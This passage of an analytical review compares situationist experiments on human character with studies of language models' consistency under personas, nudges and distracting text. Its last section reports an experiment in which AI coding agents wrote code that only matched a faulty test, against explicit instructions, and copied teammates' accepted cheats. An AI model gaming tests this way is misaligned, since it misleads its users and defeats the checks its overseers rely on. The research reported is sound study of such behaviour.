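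That last result seems to conflict with the ADHD study, where personas changed both. This may be because asking for a diary of a distracted person's day is a request to display the trait, whereas giving a psychological task isn't.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google (2026) turned questionnaire items into decisions. They started with 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 161 that made sense as advice. For each statement, they generated 16 situations in which a user has to choose between an action in line with it and one against it. Human checkers removed the poor ones, leaving 2,357 situational judgment tests. For each test, ten people from a pool of 550 chose the action they preferred. The researchers then put each situation to 25 models 20 times, asked for a clear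 recommendation, and had another model classify the replies.

In one situation, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking at once. In general, the largest models matched the majority almost perfectly when people were unanimous. When only 80 to 90% of people agreed, even the best models went against the majority in 15 to 20% of cases, and small models did much worse.

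When people were evenly split, a model still tended to give the same recommendation in more than 90% of its runs, and different models favoured different sides. Taubenfeld and colleagues call this overconfidence, which is fair if we want a model to reflect the range of opinion in a population. But the comparison is between ten people who each answered once and one model that answered 20 times. A person who answered 20 times, without remembering their earlier answers, might well give the same advice almost every time too. The test shows that models are stable under exact repetition, but not that they are more rigid than a person.

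To compare self-reports with choices, the researchers had the models rate their agreement with the statements and looked only at situations where people disagreed about what to do. Every model's self-ratings fell in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

This contrast is less damning than it looks, because the analysis kept only situations in which people were fairly evenly split. People who considered themselves cautious may often have chosen the impulsive action too, but the researchers have no self-reports from them to check this.

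The Google study's more telling finding is that the models that rated themselves higher on a trait often weren't the ones that acted on it more. Even in people, trait questionnaires correlate at only .18 to .56 with average daily behaviour. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about .40 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so models' self-reports could be as informative as many people's and still fail this test. The study does show that a model's advice can't be reliably inferred from its questionnaire score. Advice to a user is also different from what a model does when it has to act itself.

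### Simulated people

Companies and researchers also use models to simulate people, for example to test a survey before sending it to real respondents. Each simulated person, or persona, should vary across situations as a real person would.

The claim that models handle such variation badly comes partly from the paper that introduced the Reddit data, in which Harry and colleagues called language models "state-blind" on the basis of a fairly narrow test. They asked three models 127 questions, either with no profile in the prompt or with one of six psychological profiles, such as an anxious person who seeks reassurance or a driven one who wants to act. They then measured how similar the answers were in meaning.

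Adding a psychological profile changed the answers, but which profile was added made little difference (p = .054, just short of the usual threshold). The experiment tested whether answers differ with the profile supplied, but did not follow a model or persona from one situation to another. Some of the similarity between answers may be appropriate, since an anxious user and a confident user can need the same advice in a different tone. A measure of meaning may also barely detect differences in tone.

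Harry and Feng (2026) make a more general argument in *Personas Are Not People*, using the example of a resident who ignores a flood warning from the city but leaves at once when a neighbour knocks. A persona that "distrusts authorities" suggests that no warning will work, and one without that distrust suggests that any warning will, so neither captures how this resident reacts.

They turn this into a proof. They take the person-by-situation interaction and remove whatever is typical of people of the same general type. What remains is specific to the person. A simulation with a fixed persona has only three ingredients, namely the persona, the situation and chance. The proof then needs two main assumptions:

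- Whoever wrote the persona knew nothing about the person's specific reactions beyond the person's type and demographic details.
- The situations in which the person appears reveal nothing about those reactions either. This fails if, for instance, people join the online communities that bring out a particular side of them.

Under some technical conditions, it follows that the simulated reactions have zero covariance with the person's specific reactions, no matter how long the persona is or how capable the model is.

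The proof depends mostly on its assumption about the writer. A persona for Child 9 from the summer camp could state that the child becomes verbally aggressive when an adult gives a warning and is milder than most when another child is friendly. That text never changes, yet it contains exactly the information that the proof assumes is missing. Harry and Feng accept that a persona built from someone's responses in several situations would break the assumption. Their result therefore applies to thin personas made of demographics and general traits, not to all fixed personas.

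They also offer a version for cases where the assumptions hold only approximately:

|covariance| ≤ 4*M*² √((ε₁ + ε₂)/2)

Here *M* is the largest possible size of a reaction, ε₁ is the amount of information about the specific reactions that leaks into the persona, and ε₂ is the amount that leaks through the situation. Harry and Feng conclude that a small leak allows only a small covariance. But the covariance can never exceed *M*², so the formula rules out nothing once the leaks total 1/8 nat, or about 0.18 bits. A yes-or-no answer can carry one bit, so a persona based on a two-hour interview could easily leak more than that.

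The proposed remedy stores several identities for each person, such as parent and employee, and uses a rule to pick the one that fits the situation. But the stored identities don't change either, and the rule uses only the person's fixed details and the situation, so the same limit should apply to the remedy by the proof's logic.

Harry and Feng tested both designs on the Reddit users, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model. Each persona consisted of five sentences based on the user's most extreme scores for values, motivation and attitudes to risk. The model rated how it was coming across on the Big Five as it was about to write a short post. With the persona alone, differences between the simulated people accounted for 91% of the variation, but the model had no situation to react to because it wasn't told which community the post was for. When the prompt named the community, the share was 80%,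 which is the fairer figure. With the remedy, the share averaged 28.5%, with estimates for single traits ranging from −25% for neuroticism to 59% for conscientiousness. A true share can't be negative, but these estimates include a correction for chance that can push them below zero.

With the correction, the reported figure for real users is 1.3%, which means the earlier paper's uncorrected 26% was almost entirely due to chance. Scores this noisy would hide most differences between people, so the low figure doesn't show that people hardly differ.

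The experience-sampling studies are a better standard. They put the share of variance between people at 16% to 33%, and the laboratory study with very uniform situations found up to 56%. The 80% share for persona-bound models is well above all of these, so the models seem to vary less across situations than people do. How much less is uncertain, because the personas exaggerated each user's most unusual traits, the situation was only the name of a community, and the model rated itself instead of writing the post.

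None of the designs reproduced the specific reactions of individual users. The correlations were .026 and .025 for the fixed personas and .004 for the remedy, and the differences between them were too small for this test to detect.

Harry and Feng also tried to reproduce a survey of 829 Black adults in the United States about advertisements for a clinical trial. Among the real respondents, both those who trusted the healthcare system and those who distrusted it liked an advertisement about blood pressure less, relative to one about contributing to science, than neutral respondents did. All six coefficients summarising this pattern were negative, and simulated respondents with a stated level of trust gave the right sign for five.

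The researchers then added one sentence naming the advertisement's theme, which the headline had already made clear. After this change, none of the six coefficients had the right sign. The ratings still followed the stated level of trust almost mechanically, at about 2, 3 and 4 out of 5 for distrust, neutrality and trust. But the extra sentence had raised the average for neutral respondents who saw the science advertisement from 3.09 to 3.49, and all six coefficients used that average as their baseline.

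## Experiments that change one feature of a person's situation

Situationism became famous through experiments in which researchers put people in nearly identical situations, changed one detail, and counted how many acted differently. Philosophers later used them to argue that most people lack virtues such as compassion. Some of the experiments have held up much better than others.

### Helping a stranger

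In 1972 the psychologists Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones and none in others. As each caller left, an assistant dropped a folder of papers in the caller's path. Fourteen of the 16 callers who found a dime helped pick up the papers, compared with 1 of the 25 who found nothing. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) opens with this result. The philosopher Doris writes that a greedy caller who finds the dime will likely help, while a caring caller who doesn't find one very likely won't.

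The result is too large to take at face value. It corresponds to a correlation of .85, about twice the size of the famous situation effects that Funder and Ozer collected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) notes problems in replicating the study, but Isen (2001) refers to dozens of other studies in which good feelings made people more helpful or generous. A small piece of luck probably makes people somewhat more helpful, but it is unlikely to raise the share who help from 4% to 88%.

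Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, tested a more ordinary pressure, being late, on students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk, either on jobs for seminary graduates or on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a beaten man whom two religious officials have passed by. An assistant then sent the student to another building to record the talk. The assistant told some students that they had a few minutes to spare, some that the recording assistant was ready, and some that they were already late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

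Sixteen of the 40 students offered some kind of help: 5 of the 8 with time to spare (63%), 10 of the 22 in the middle group (45%) and 1 of the 10 who were late (10%). The effect looks large, but its exact size is very uncertain because the groups were small.

The study is famous mainly because some students stepped over the man on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan. Of the students due to speak on the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. Darley and Batson found no significant effect of the topic and concluded that thinking about the parable did not increase helping. But with so few students, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 54. A blog post, *Good Samaritans in experiments*, rightly objects to treating this as evidence of no effect. The published averages imply that only four students were both late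 and due to speak on the parable.

Darley and Batson had also given the students questionnaires about their approach to religion, such as whether they valued it for its own sake. None of the three scores predicted who would help. But with 40 people, a correlation has to reach about .31 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably have missed a trait effect of the usual size. The questionnaires also did not measure compassion.

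Darley and Batson were more sympathetic to the students than many later accounts are. In interviews afterwards, some students said they had not taken in the man's possible distress as they passed. Others arrived anxious, apparently after deciding not to stop. The students were late for someone who was relying on them, and the researchers suggest that "conflict, rather than callousness" can explain why they kept going.

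The presence of other people can also discourage helping. In a 1969 experiment by Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin, participants heard a crash in the next room, followed by a woman's scream and cries of pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 70% of those who were alone helped, but only 7% of those who sat with a stranger who did nothing.

The finding that people help less when others are present has more support than the dime finding. Macmillan's *Altruism*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment in which people heard what they believed was someone having an epileptic seizure. They usually helped if they thought nobody else could hear, but fewer than a third did if they thought four others could. In another study, researchers dropped coins or pencils during 1,497 elevator rides in three cities. When one passenger was present, 40% helped, compared with 20% when there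 were five others. Even 20% is far above the 4% of Isen and Levin's callers who helped without finding a dime, which suggests that their comparison group was unusually unhelpful.

A person in trouble may still be better off in a crowd. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) analysed 219 security-camera recordings of aggressive incidents in public places in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of the incidents, but on average only 3.8 of the 16.3 bystanders present did, or about 23%. The recordings are good evidence against the idea that crowds just stand and watch, but they don't show whether each person would have been more likely to intervene if alone.

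### Milgram's obedience experiments

Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) examined harm rather than help. Forty men came to Yale University for what they believed was a memory experiment. Each acted as a teacher and read word pairs to a learner in the next room. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to give an electric shock, starting at 15 volts and going up one switch at a time to 450. The learner was working with Milgram and received no shocks. He pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts and then fell silent. Whenever a teacher objected, the experimenter used up to four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

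All 40 men went to at least 300 volts, and 26 went to 450. A group of Yale psychology students had predicted that about 1% would go to 450. Many of the men sweated, trembled or stuttered, and some condemned what they were doing while they continued.

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined the 21 in which obedience meant going to 450 volts and found that 323 of 740 participants (43.6%) did so. The rate ranged from 2.5% to 92.5% across these versions.

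| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant reads the words while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Learner protests from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
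| Participant chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 |

In the last row, where nobody told participants to increase the shocks, almost all of them stopped short of the maximum. This is hard to reconcile with the popular idea that the experiments uncovered hidden cruelty. Milgram explained the participants' conflict by two widely shared dispositions, one against harming people and one towards obeying legitimate authority. The experiments are therefore evidence about which disposition prevails under which conditions, and poor evidence that people lack dispositions.

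Small differences in obedience between versions of Milgram's experiment are weak evidence that the changed feature mattered. Milgram ran one version twice with different actors, and the number of participants who went to 450 volts fell from 26 of 40 to 20 of 40, a gap that chance could easily produce. When he moved the same version from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, the number was 19. Haslam and colleagues found reliable effects of the learner's closeness, the experimenter's absence and other teachers' refusal, but not of the setting. Textbooks still often cite the Bridgeport result as evidence that a prestigious setting increases obedience.

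There are more serious doubts about what the participants thought they were doing. Haslam and colleagues note that many seem to have been sceptical about the set-up, and obedience from someone who suspects the shocks are fake does not show a willingness to torture. They also note that recordings show the experimenter often going beyond the four prompts. In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) uses archival research to argue that Milgram refined the procedure until it produced high obedience, pressed participants to explain themselves in terms of obedience, and edited his film to play down resistance. Lönnqvist still accepts that the studies show that situations influence behaviour.

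Later experiments also found that most participants obeyed. *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* reports that 35 of 40 participants pressed every button in a ten-button version. According to *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed the experimenter in a series of studies that included orders to give real shocks.

Why people comply is less clear. In *Nothing by mere authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014) found that appeals to the value of science were more effective than orders at getting participants to comply. If this was also true in Milgram's laboratory, many participants were pursuing a goal they thought worthwhile but were badly mistaken about what it justified, which is a different failing from having no settled values.

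### The argument against character

Doris and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, used these experiments against virtue ethics, the approach to morality that gives good character the central place and goes back to Aristotle. Their argument has four steps:

1. Virtue ethics needs global traits. People who have compassion, for example, must show it reliably both over time and across very different situations, including difficult ones.
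2. If most people had such traits, careful observation would find most people acting consistently in this way.
3. Observation finds instead that conduct changes with the situation, often because of something minor.
4. Most people therefore lack global virtues, and global vices too.

Doris accepts that a few people may be exceptions to this conclusion, and that a person often behaves similarly when much the same situation recurs. Harman goes further in a 1999 abstract listed on PhilArchive, denying that there is any evidence for character traits in the relevant sense. Harman argues that people who explain conduct by character routinely overlook the situation, and that this habit is harmful enough that we should try to break it. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, replies that psychologists found this error in laboratories and have not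 shown that it pervades ordinary judgments of people.

Doris has better evidence of overconfidence. In one study, people estimated that someone who was more honest than another person in one situation had about an 80% chance of being more honest in the next. The measured correlation between situations was only .23. For normally distributed scores, the chance that two people keep their order is

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

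which gives 57% when *r* is .23. Knowing who was more honest last time is thus only a little better than tossing a coin.

Doris proposes replacing global traits with **local traits**, which are stable over time but tied to narrow circumstances. Someone might reliably pick up a stranger's dropped papers after finding a dime and walk past them otherwise. Doris calls such a person "dime-finding, dropped-paper compassionate". One person can have both good and bad local traits, so honesty in one setting is weak evidence of honesty elsewhere. Funder's worry about ever finer conditions also applies, since a long enough list of local traits only records what someone has already done.

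Doris's practical advice doesn't depend on local traits. Suppose a colleague you have been flirting with invites you to dinner while your spouse is away. Doris advises declining the invitation rather than relying on yourself to stay faithful after you have been drinking. The advice seems sound, because people are poor at predicting how they will act under pressure. When Milgram described his experiment to people and asked how far they would go, the average answer was about 150 volts, and nobody expected to go past 300.

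### Replies from virtue ethics

Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about errors*, accepts the data for the sake of argument but denies that the experiments test character properly. He objects that experimenters classify situations by their own description, which the participant may not share. An experimenter may record that a student failed to help a sick man, while the student thought of himself as keeping an appointment. Sreenivasan also objects that some of the behaviour is only marginally relevant to the trait, and that the experimenters ignore whether virtue called for the response. The dropped papers seem to illustrate the last two problems, since a compassionate person may sometimes leave a stranger to pick up her own papers.

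The point about descriptions is right, but we could use it to explain away any evidence against consistent character, because almost everyone looks consistent if we can redescribe each situation after seeing what they did. To avoid this, researchers have to find out how people see a situation before observing their behaviour, much as the summer-camp researchers did.

Rachana Kamtekar, whose 2004 reply the encyclopedia summarises, thinks that Harman and Doris misunderstand virtue. For Aristotle, virtue includes judging and feeling appropriately, and it depends on practical wisdom, the ability to reason well about how to live. A wise person acts differently in different circumstances, which may look inconsistent to an outsider but makes sense given the person's values and plans. *Virtue, character and situation* makes the related objection that the data favour local traits only if a trait is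 a link between a stimulus and a response. If traits are inner inclinations, a person can be inclined to help and still not do so because another inclination is stronger.

Doris anticipated part of this, arguing that a person with admirable perceptions but average conduct is not much of a moral ideal. Some of the hurried seminarians also seem not to have noticed that the man might need help, so the situation affected their moral perception as well as their actions. Kamtekar's view can explain why a good person might leave a sick man to keep a more urgent promise, but not why practical wisdom would depend on finding a dime.

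The most common reply is that virtue is rare. Plato and Aristotle both thought so, and on their view we should expect most people to fail demanding tests, so the experiments don't count against virtue as an ideal. Doris concedes this but argues that it weakens the appeal of virtue ethics, which attracted many philosophers by promising a realistic account of how people develop and act. If almost nobody has the virtues, they explain very little of what people do, and defenders of virtue ethics need to show that aiming at such an ideal improves conduct more than, say, avoiding temptation does.

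Christian Miller suggests that most people have **mixed traits**, which are global but neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. Such a trait might combine real concern for people in distress with a strong fear of embarrassment. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver argue that this fear explains much of the behavior in the bystander experiments. A person with this trait would help when alone but hesitate beside a calm stranger.

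Mixed traits and local traits can fit the same results, but they predict different behavior in new situations. If fear of embarrassment is a lasting trait, the person who hesitates beside a stranger in the laboratory should also hesitate to question a rude colleague or challenge an experimenter. If all traits are local, we should expect little connection between these behaviors. Mixed traits seem more promising because they at least predict something about other situations, but testing them requires observing the same people in several situations.

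### Reasons to act differently

Most of these replies depend on whether a change in the situation gives the person a reason to act differently. A feature is **relevant** if changing it gives the person such a reason, and **irrelevant** if it doesn't. The reason may come from the likely consequences, from what the person owes to someone, or from evidence about either. A lifeguard who swims out to one bather and not another because only the first is struggling is acting consistently. A lifeguard who swims out only after eating a good breakfast is acting inconsistently, because breakfast is irrelevant to whether a bather needs help.

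Badhwar points out in *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue* that irrelevant influences would be a problem for almost every ethical theory. If people unknowingly do most things for a bad reason or for no reason, the problem is as serious for a theory of duty as for a theory of virtue.

| Change in the situation | Change in behaviour | Reason to act differently |
|---|---|---|
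| Caller finds a dime | Helping rises from 4% to 88% | None |
| Different actors play Milgram's experimenter and learner | Full obedience falls from 65% to 50% | Probably none |
| Student is late | Helping falls from 63% to 10% | Weak: someone is waiting |
| A stranger ignores the scream | Helping falls from 70% to 7% | Weak: perhaps nothing is wrong |
| Participant may choose the level of shock | Full obedience falls from 62.5% to 2.5% | Strong: nobody is asking for severe shocks |

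Sorting the results this way weakens the claim that trivial details control moral conduct. Among the irrelevant features, only the dime had an enormous effect, and that result is the least trustworthy in the table. The effect of changing the actors may be due to chance.

But a relevant feature doesn't excuse every response to it. Someone who is a few minutes late has reason to hurry, but that is a poor reason to ignore a man who may be seriously ill. A person can also respond to a relevant feature for an irrelevant reason, such as staying seated after hearing a scream because getting up would be embarrassing. A fair judgment depends on whether the change in behaviour is out of proportion to the reason, given what the person knew and believed at the time.

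### One observation per person

In each of these experiments, different people took part under different conditions, so nobody saw how the late seminarians would have behaved with time to spare. Many populations could therefore have produced the same percentages. The table shows three of them, each with 100 imaginary students, 63 of whom help when they have time and 10 when they are late.

| | Help both times | Help only with time to spare | Help only when late | Never help |
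|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students differ in how readily they help | 10 | 53 | 0 | 37 |
| Students react in opposite ways | 0 | 63 | 10 | 27 |
| Students are all alike and act partly by chance | 6 | 57 | 4 | 33 |

In the first population, character matters a great deal. Some students help even when late, some only when they have time, and some never. Students in the second population have equally firm habits, but a few help only when late. In the third, every student has the same 63% chance of helping with time to spare and the same 10% chance when late, so they have no lasting differences. Darley and Batson's design can't distinguish these three populations.

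Such an experiment can put an upper limit on how many people are reliably compassionate. If only 10% of students help when they are late, at most 10% would help whether or not they were late. Only one of ten late students helped, so the true figure could be considerably higher, but the bystander and obedience experiments also suggest that it is low. These results support the claim that few people meet a demanding standard of virtue, provided that the standard required them to act in these situations. People could still have stable differences in how readily they help or obey.

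Even the low correlations between situations are weaker evidence for that further claim than they appear. In the first population, readiness to help and the time available completely determine whether each student helps. Yet the correlation between helping in the two conditions is only .26, because 53 of the 100 students help in one condition but not the other. To find out which population the seminarians belonged to, a researcher would have to observe each student several times when late and several times with time to spare.

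## Experiments that change one cue in a model's prompt

Researchers can observe the same language model many times with and without a cue, whereas Darley and Batson observed each seminarian only once. Some researchers have used cues from experiments on people, which in a few cases allows them to compare models and people directly.

### Nudges in a game with hidden prizes

The best comparison reuses a game that Callaway and colleagues gave to people in 2023. The player sees a table in which each column is a basket and each row is a type of prize worth a stated number of points. The cells show how many of each prize a basket holds, but they are hidden until the player uncovers them one at a time, usually for two points each. The player then picks a basket and receives the total value of its prizes. Picking at random earns about 150 points, and the best strategy known earns about 184.

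Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, turned the game into text and gave it to 14 models. They added nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any options. One nudge was a default basket, which the player could accept or decline at the start. People chose this basket 51% of the time when it wasn't the default and 88% when it was. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted the default every time.

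Other models stayed near the human rate. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the paper that covered eight of the models, reported rates of 89% to 91% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the 2026 version, several stronger models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not differ significantly from people either.

Accepting every default was a good strategy in this game, even though it looks mindless. The default was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value, so it was usually a decent choice. The models that always accepted it earned about 180 points on average. People earned 175 with the default available, and no model earned more than 167 without it. People also accepted the default at the start about as often when another basket was better as when the default was best.

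Suggestions are a better test, because the game picked the suggested basket at random and uncovered only its largest cell. When the suggestion came at the start, people took it 35% of the time (37% in the earlier version, which used a different statistical model). All eight models in the earlier version took it more often, from 62% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99% for Claude 3 Haiku. As a result, all eight earned significantly fewer points than people in these rounds, and some did worse than picking at random.

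When the suggestion came after the player had provisionally chosen a basket, people took it 25% of the time and o3 Mini 7%. Cherep and colleagues treat such changes as a sign of instability, since the timing doesn't affect the suggested basket's value. But a player who has already searched has probably found a better basket than a random one, so some drop in acceptance is sensible.

The newer models' results depended heavily on how much they reasoned before acting. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time and took 64% of early suggestions. With medium reasoning, it chose the default less often than people did. Cherep and colleagues estimate that medium reasoning cost over 100 times as much as minimal reasoning in the default game. So the same model can be easier or harder to sway than a person, depending on its reasoning setting, which a company may lower to save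 money.

### Ceilings and temperature

The default moved people by 37 percentage points. A model that starts at 51% can move by at most 49 points, even if it then always accepts. Such a model therefore can't look much more malleable than people when the effect is measured in percentage points.

The effect looks very different when measured in odds, the chance of choosing the default divided by the chance of not choosing it. The default multiplied people's odds by about 7. For a model that goes from 51% to 99%, the odds rise about 95-fold, and for one that reaches 100%, they become infinite. Near the ceiling, a few choices against the default determine whether a model looks ten times or a hundred times as malleable as a person. Reporting the percentages with and without the cue is more informative.

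A less visible problem is that a low temperature can exaggerate a cue's effect. Cherep and colleagues set the temperature to 0.2 for every model that allowed it. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the odds between two possible next words to the fifth power. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a cue raises the probability of one answer from 40% to 60%. At 0.2, the model would give that answer 12% of the time without the cue and 88% of the time with it, a shift of about 77 points instead of 20.

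Temperature matters for the comparison between old and new models as well as for the comparison with people. Models that didn't allow a temperature of 0.2 ran at their default. These were probably mainly the reasoning models, and if so, part of their apparent steadiness may come from the temperature setting.

### A simulated grocery shop

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a task that resembles ordinary work. The study rebuilt an online grocery shop from an experiment with German consumers. Agents used the shop through a web browser, reading and clicking on its pages. Each agent bought six products for a dinner with friends, choosing between two options for each, such as two kinds of coffee.

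In one condition, the shop preselected one of the two products. In another, it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. Halimeh and colleagues varied which product received the nudge, so an agent that ignored the nudges would choose the nudged product half the time.

| | People | Agents, no reasoning | Agents, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected product | about 60% | 92% | 86% |
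| Product with highest satisfaction | about 60% | 96% | 98% |

The figures for people are approximate and come from the original experiment, which used nearly the same shop and described the second kind of product as the most recommended. The figures for agents are averages over six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The gap between people and agents is much larger than in the basket game, and the agents include models from 2026.

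But the agents had almost no other basis for choosing. The user hadn't mentioned any preferences, and the original researchers had chosen pairs that consumers liked about equally. A person may ignore the nudge because they dislike one of the two breads, but an agent shopping for a stranger has no such reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the labelled product every time at both reasoning levels, but even a very slight preference, applied consistently, could produce this result.

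Customer satisfaction is also relevant, and a good assistant should consider it when the products are otherwise equal. To find out whether the agents give it too much weight, a researcher would have to make the product with higher satisfaction more expensive, or have the user ask for something that only the other product offers.

The preselected product is a clearer case, because preselection gives no information about quality. Reasoning made some models much less likely to keep it. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with high reasoning, which is what we would expect if it ignored the preselection. GPT-5.4 fell from 84% to 73%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 99% or above.

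### Unpleasant stories before a moral choice

Situationist experiments also inspired a test of moral judgment in language models. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. To give models similar distractions, they collected 30 short texts and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. In one unpleasant text, a drunk man who smells of sweat and urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station.

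They put each text before moral scenarios, joined by the word "Later", and asked each model to answer A or B. In the easy scenarios one option was clearly right, such as helping a hit-and-run victim rather than ignoring them. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the right option.

| | No text | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
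| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The paper's main result is a fall of about 30 points for Llama, a small model with about 3 billion parameters. More than two-thirds of this fall also occurred with neutral texts, such as one about brushing out a hairdo after a party, so the unpleasantness itself accounts for about 9 points. Unpleasantness had the largest effect on Qwen3, at nearly 13 points.

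The one-letter answers may explain much of the drop in Llama's score. Shaw and colleagues ran each scenario with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always answered A, regardless of the scenario, would score 50%. If the neutral texts made Llama do this in 44% of cases, its score would drop from 96% to 76% without any change in its moral preferences. The averages therefore can't show whether the texts weakened those preferences or made Llama lose track of the scenario.

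The score also uses only the probabilities of the two permitted answers, so a model that would normally have asked a question or discussed the dilemma still receives a score between 0 and 100%.

The problem remained when Shaw and colleagues let the models explain their verdicts on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. Qwen3 blamed only the other party 47% of the time without an added text and 73% to 79% of the time with one, whether the text was pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. This shift is larger than most of those the researchers emphasise, but it has little to do with emotion, since almost any extra text seems to have changed how the model interpreted the task.

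GPT-4.1's scores changed little after it read an unpleasant text. In the easy scenarios its score fell by 1 point, which was statistically significant because the study was large. The score started so close to 100% that this small drop meant a large relative increase in the model's probability of choosing the wrong option, from about 0.2% to 1.2%. In the hard scenarios, where each option broke some moral rule, its score fell from 70.9% to 70.0%, which was not a significant change. The images had weak effects on the two small models that saw them, changing their average scores by little more than 2 points at most.

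Nobody gave people the same scenarios after the same texts, so these figures don't show that any model is more distractible than a person. Some of the texts may also have been more relevant than Shaw and colleagues intended, because they addressed the model as "you" and then asked what it would do. In its written reasoning, Qwen3 considered whether an earlier bad experience with a roommate might have left "the user" in a bad mood. Like a model told to imagine a divorce, it may have been predicting how someone in that story would behave.

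In a smaller set of 50 scenarios, unpleasant texts lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points relative to neutral ones when it answered without reasoning, but by only about 1 point when it reasoned first. An instruction to ignore irrelevant context also reduced the effect in Qwen3, but not in Llama.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Much stronger models can still change their behaviour sharply when the cue seems to indicate what they can get away with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code that merely produced the answer the test expected, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified.

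When agents running gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a file showing their teammates' earlier code, labelled as accepted or rejected. The next table shows how many agents cheated for each number of accepted cheats in the file.

| | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

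One example of an accepted cheat raised the cheating rate by 77 points for gpt-4.1 and by 52 for gpt-5.6-luna, but gpt-5.6-luna had much less room to rise because it often cheated even without an example. It probably did so because the instructions for teams said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat.

An agent that sees a teammate's accepted cheat learns both that cheating works and how to do it. Vaid separated these two effects by keeping the code the same and changing its label. When a line in the file added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, the share of gpt-5.6-luna agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw one cheated anyway. So both the acceptance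 and the working example affected how often agents cheated.

The acceptance changed the likely consequences of cheating but didn't make it permissible, because the rule was still in the instructions. The agents had learned only that an automatic check would let the code through, much as an employee might learn that nobody reads the expense receipts.

Other agents could also discourage cheating. When a teammate's cheat carried no label, 64% of agents cheated, but only 21% did if an honest teammate had posted a warning in the team chat. A warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% still cheated.

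People follow one another's example too. Vaid cites experiments by Cialdini and colleagues (1990) and by Keizer and colleagues (2008) in which people broke rules more often after seeing signs that others had done so. In Milgram's laboratory, full obedience fell by more than 50 percentage points when two other teachers refused to continue. Peers can evidently influence people as much as they influenced these agents, at least in some settings. But no group of human programmers has done Vaid's task, and the agents had working code they could copy, unlike a passer-by on a littered street.

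The agents' cheating was also less persistent than a habit would be. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents that went on to the second problem cheated. Most of the effect seems to have depended on staying in the same conversation.

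Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that in another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The ranking of models may depend on the setting, as rankings of people often do.

### Whether stronger models are harder to sway

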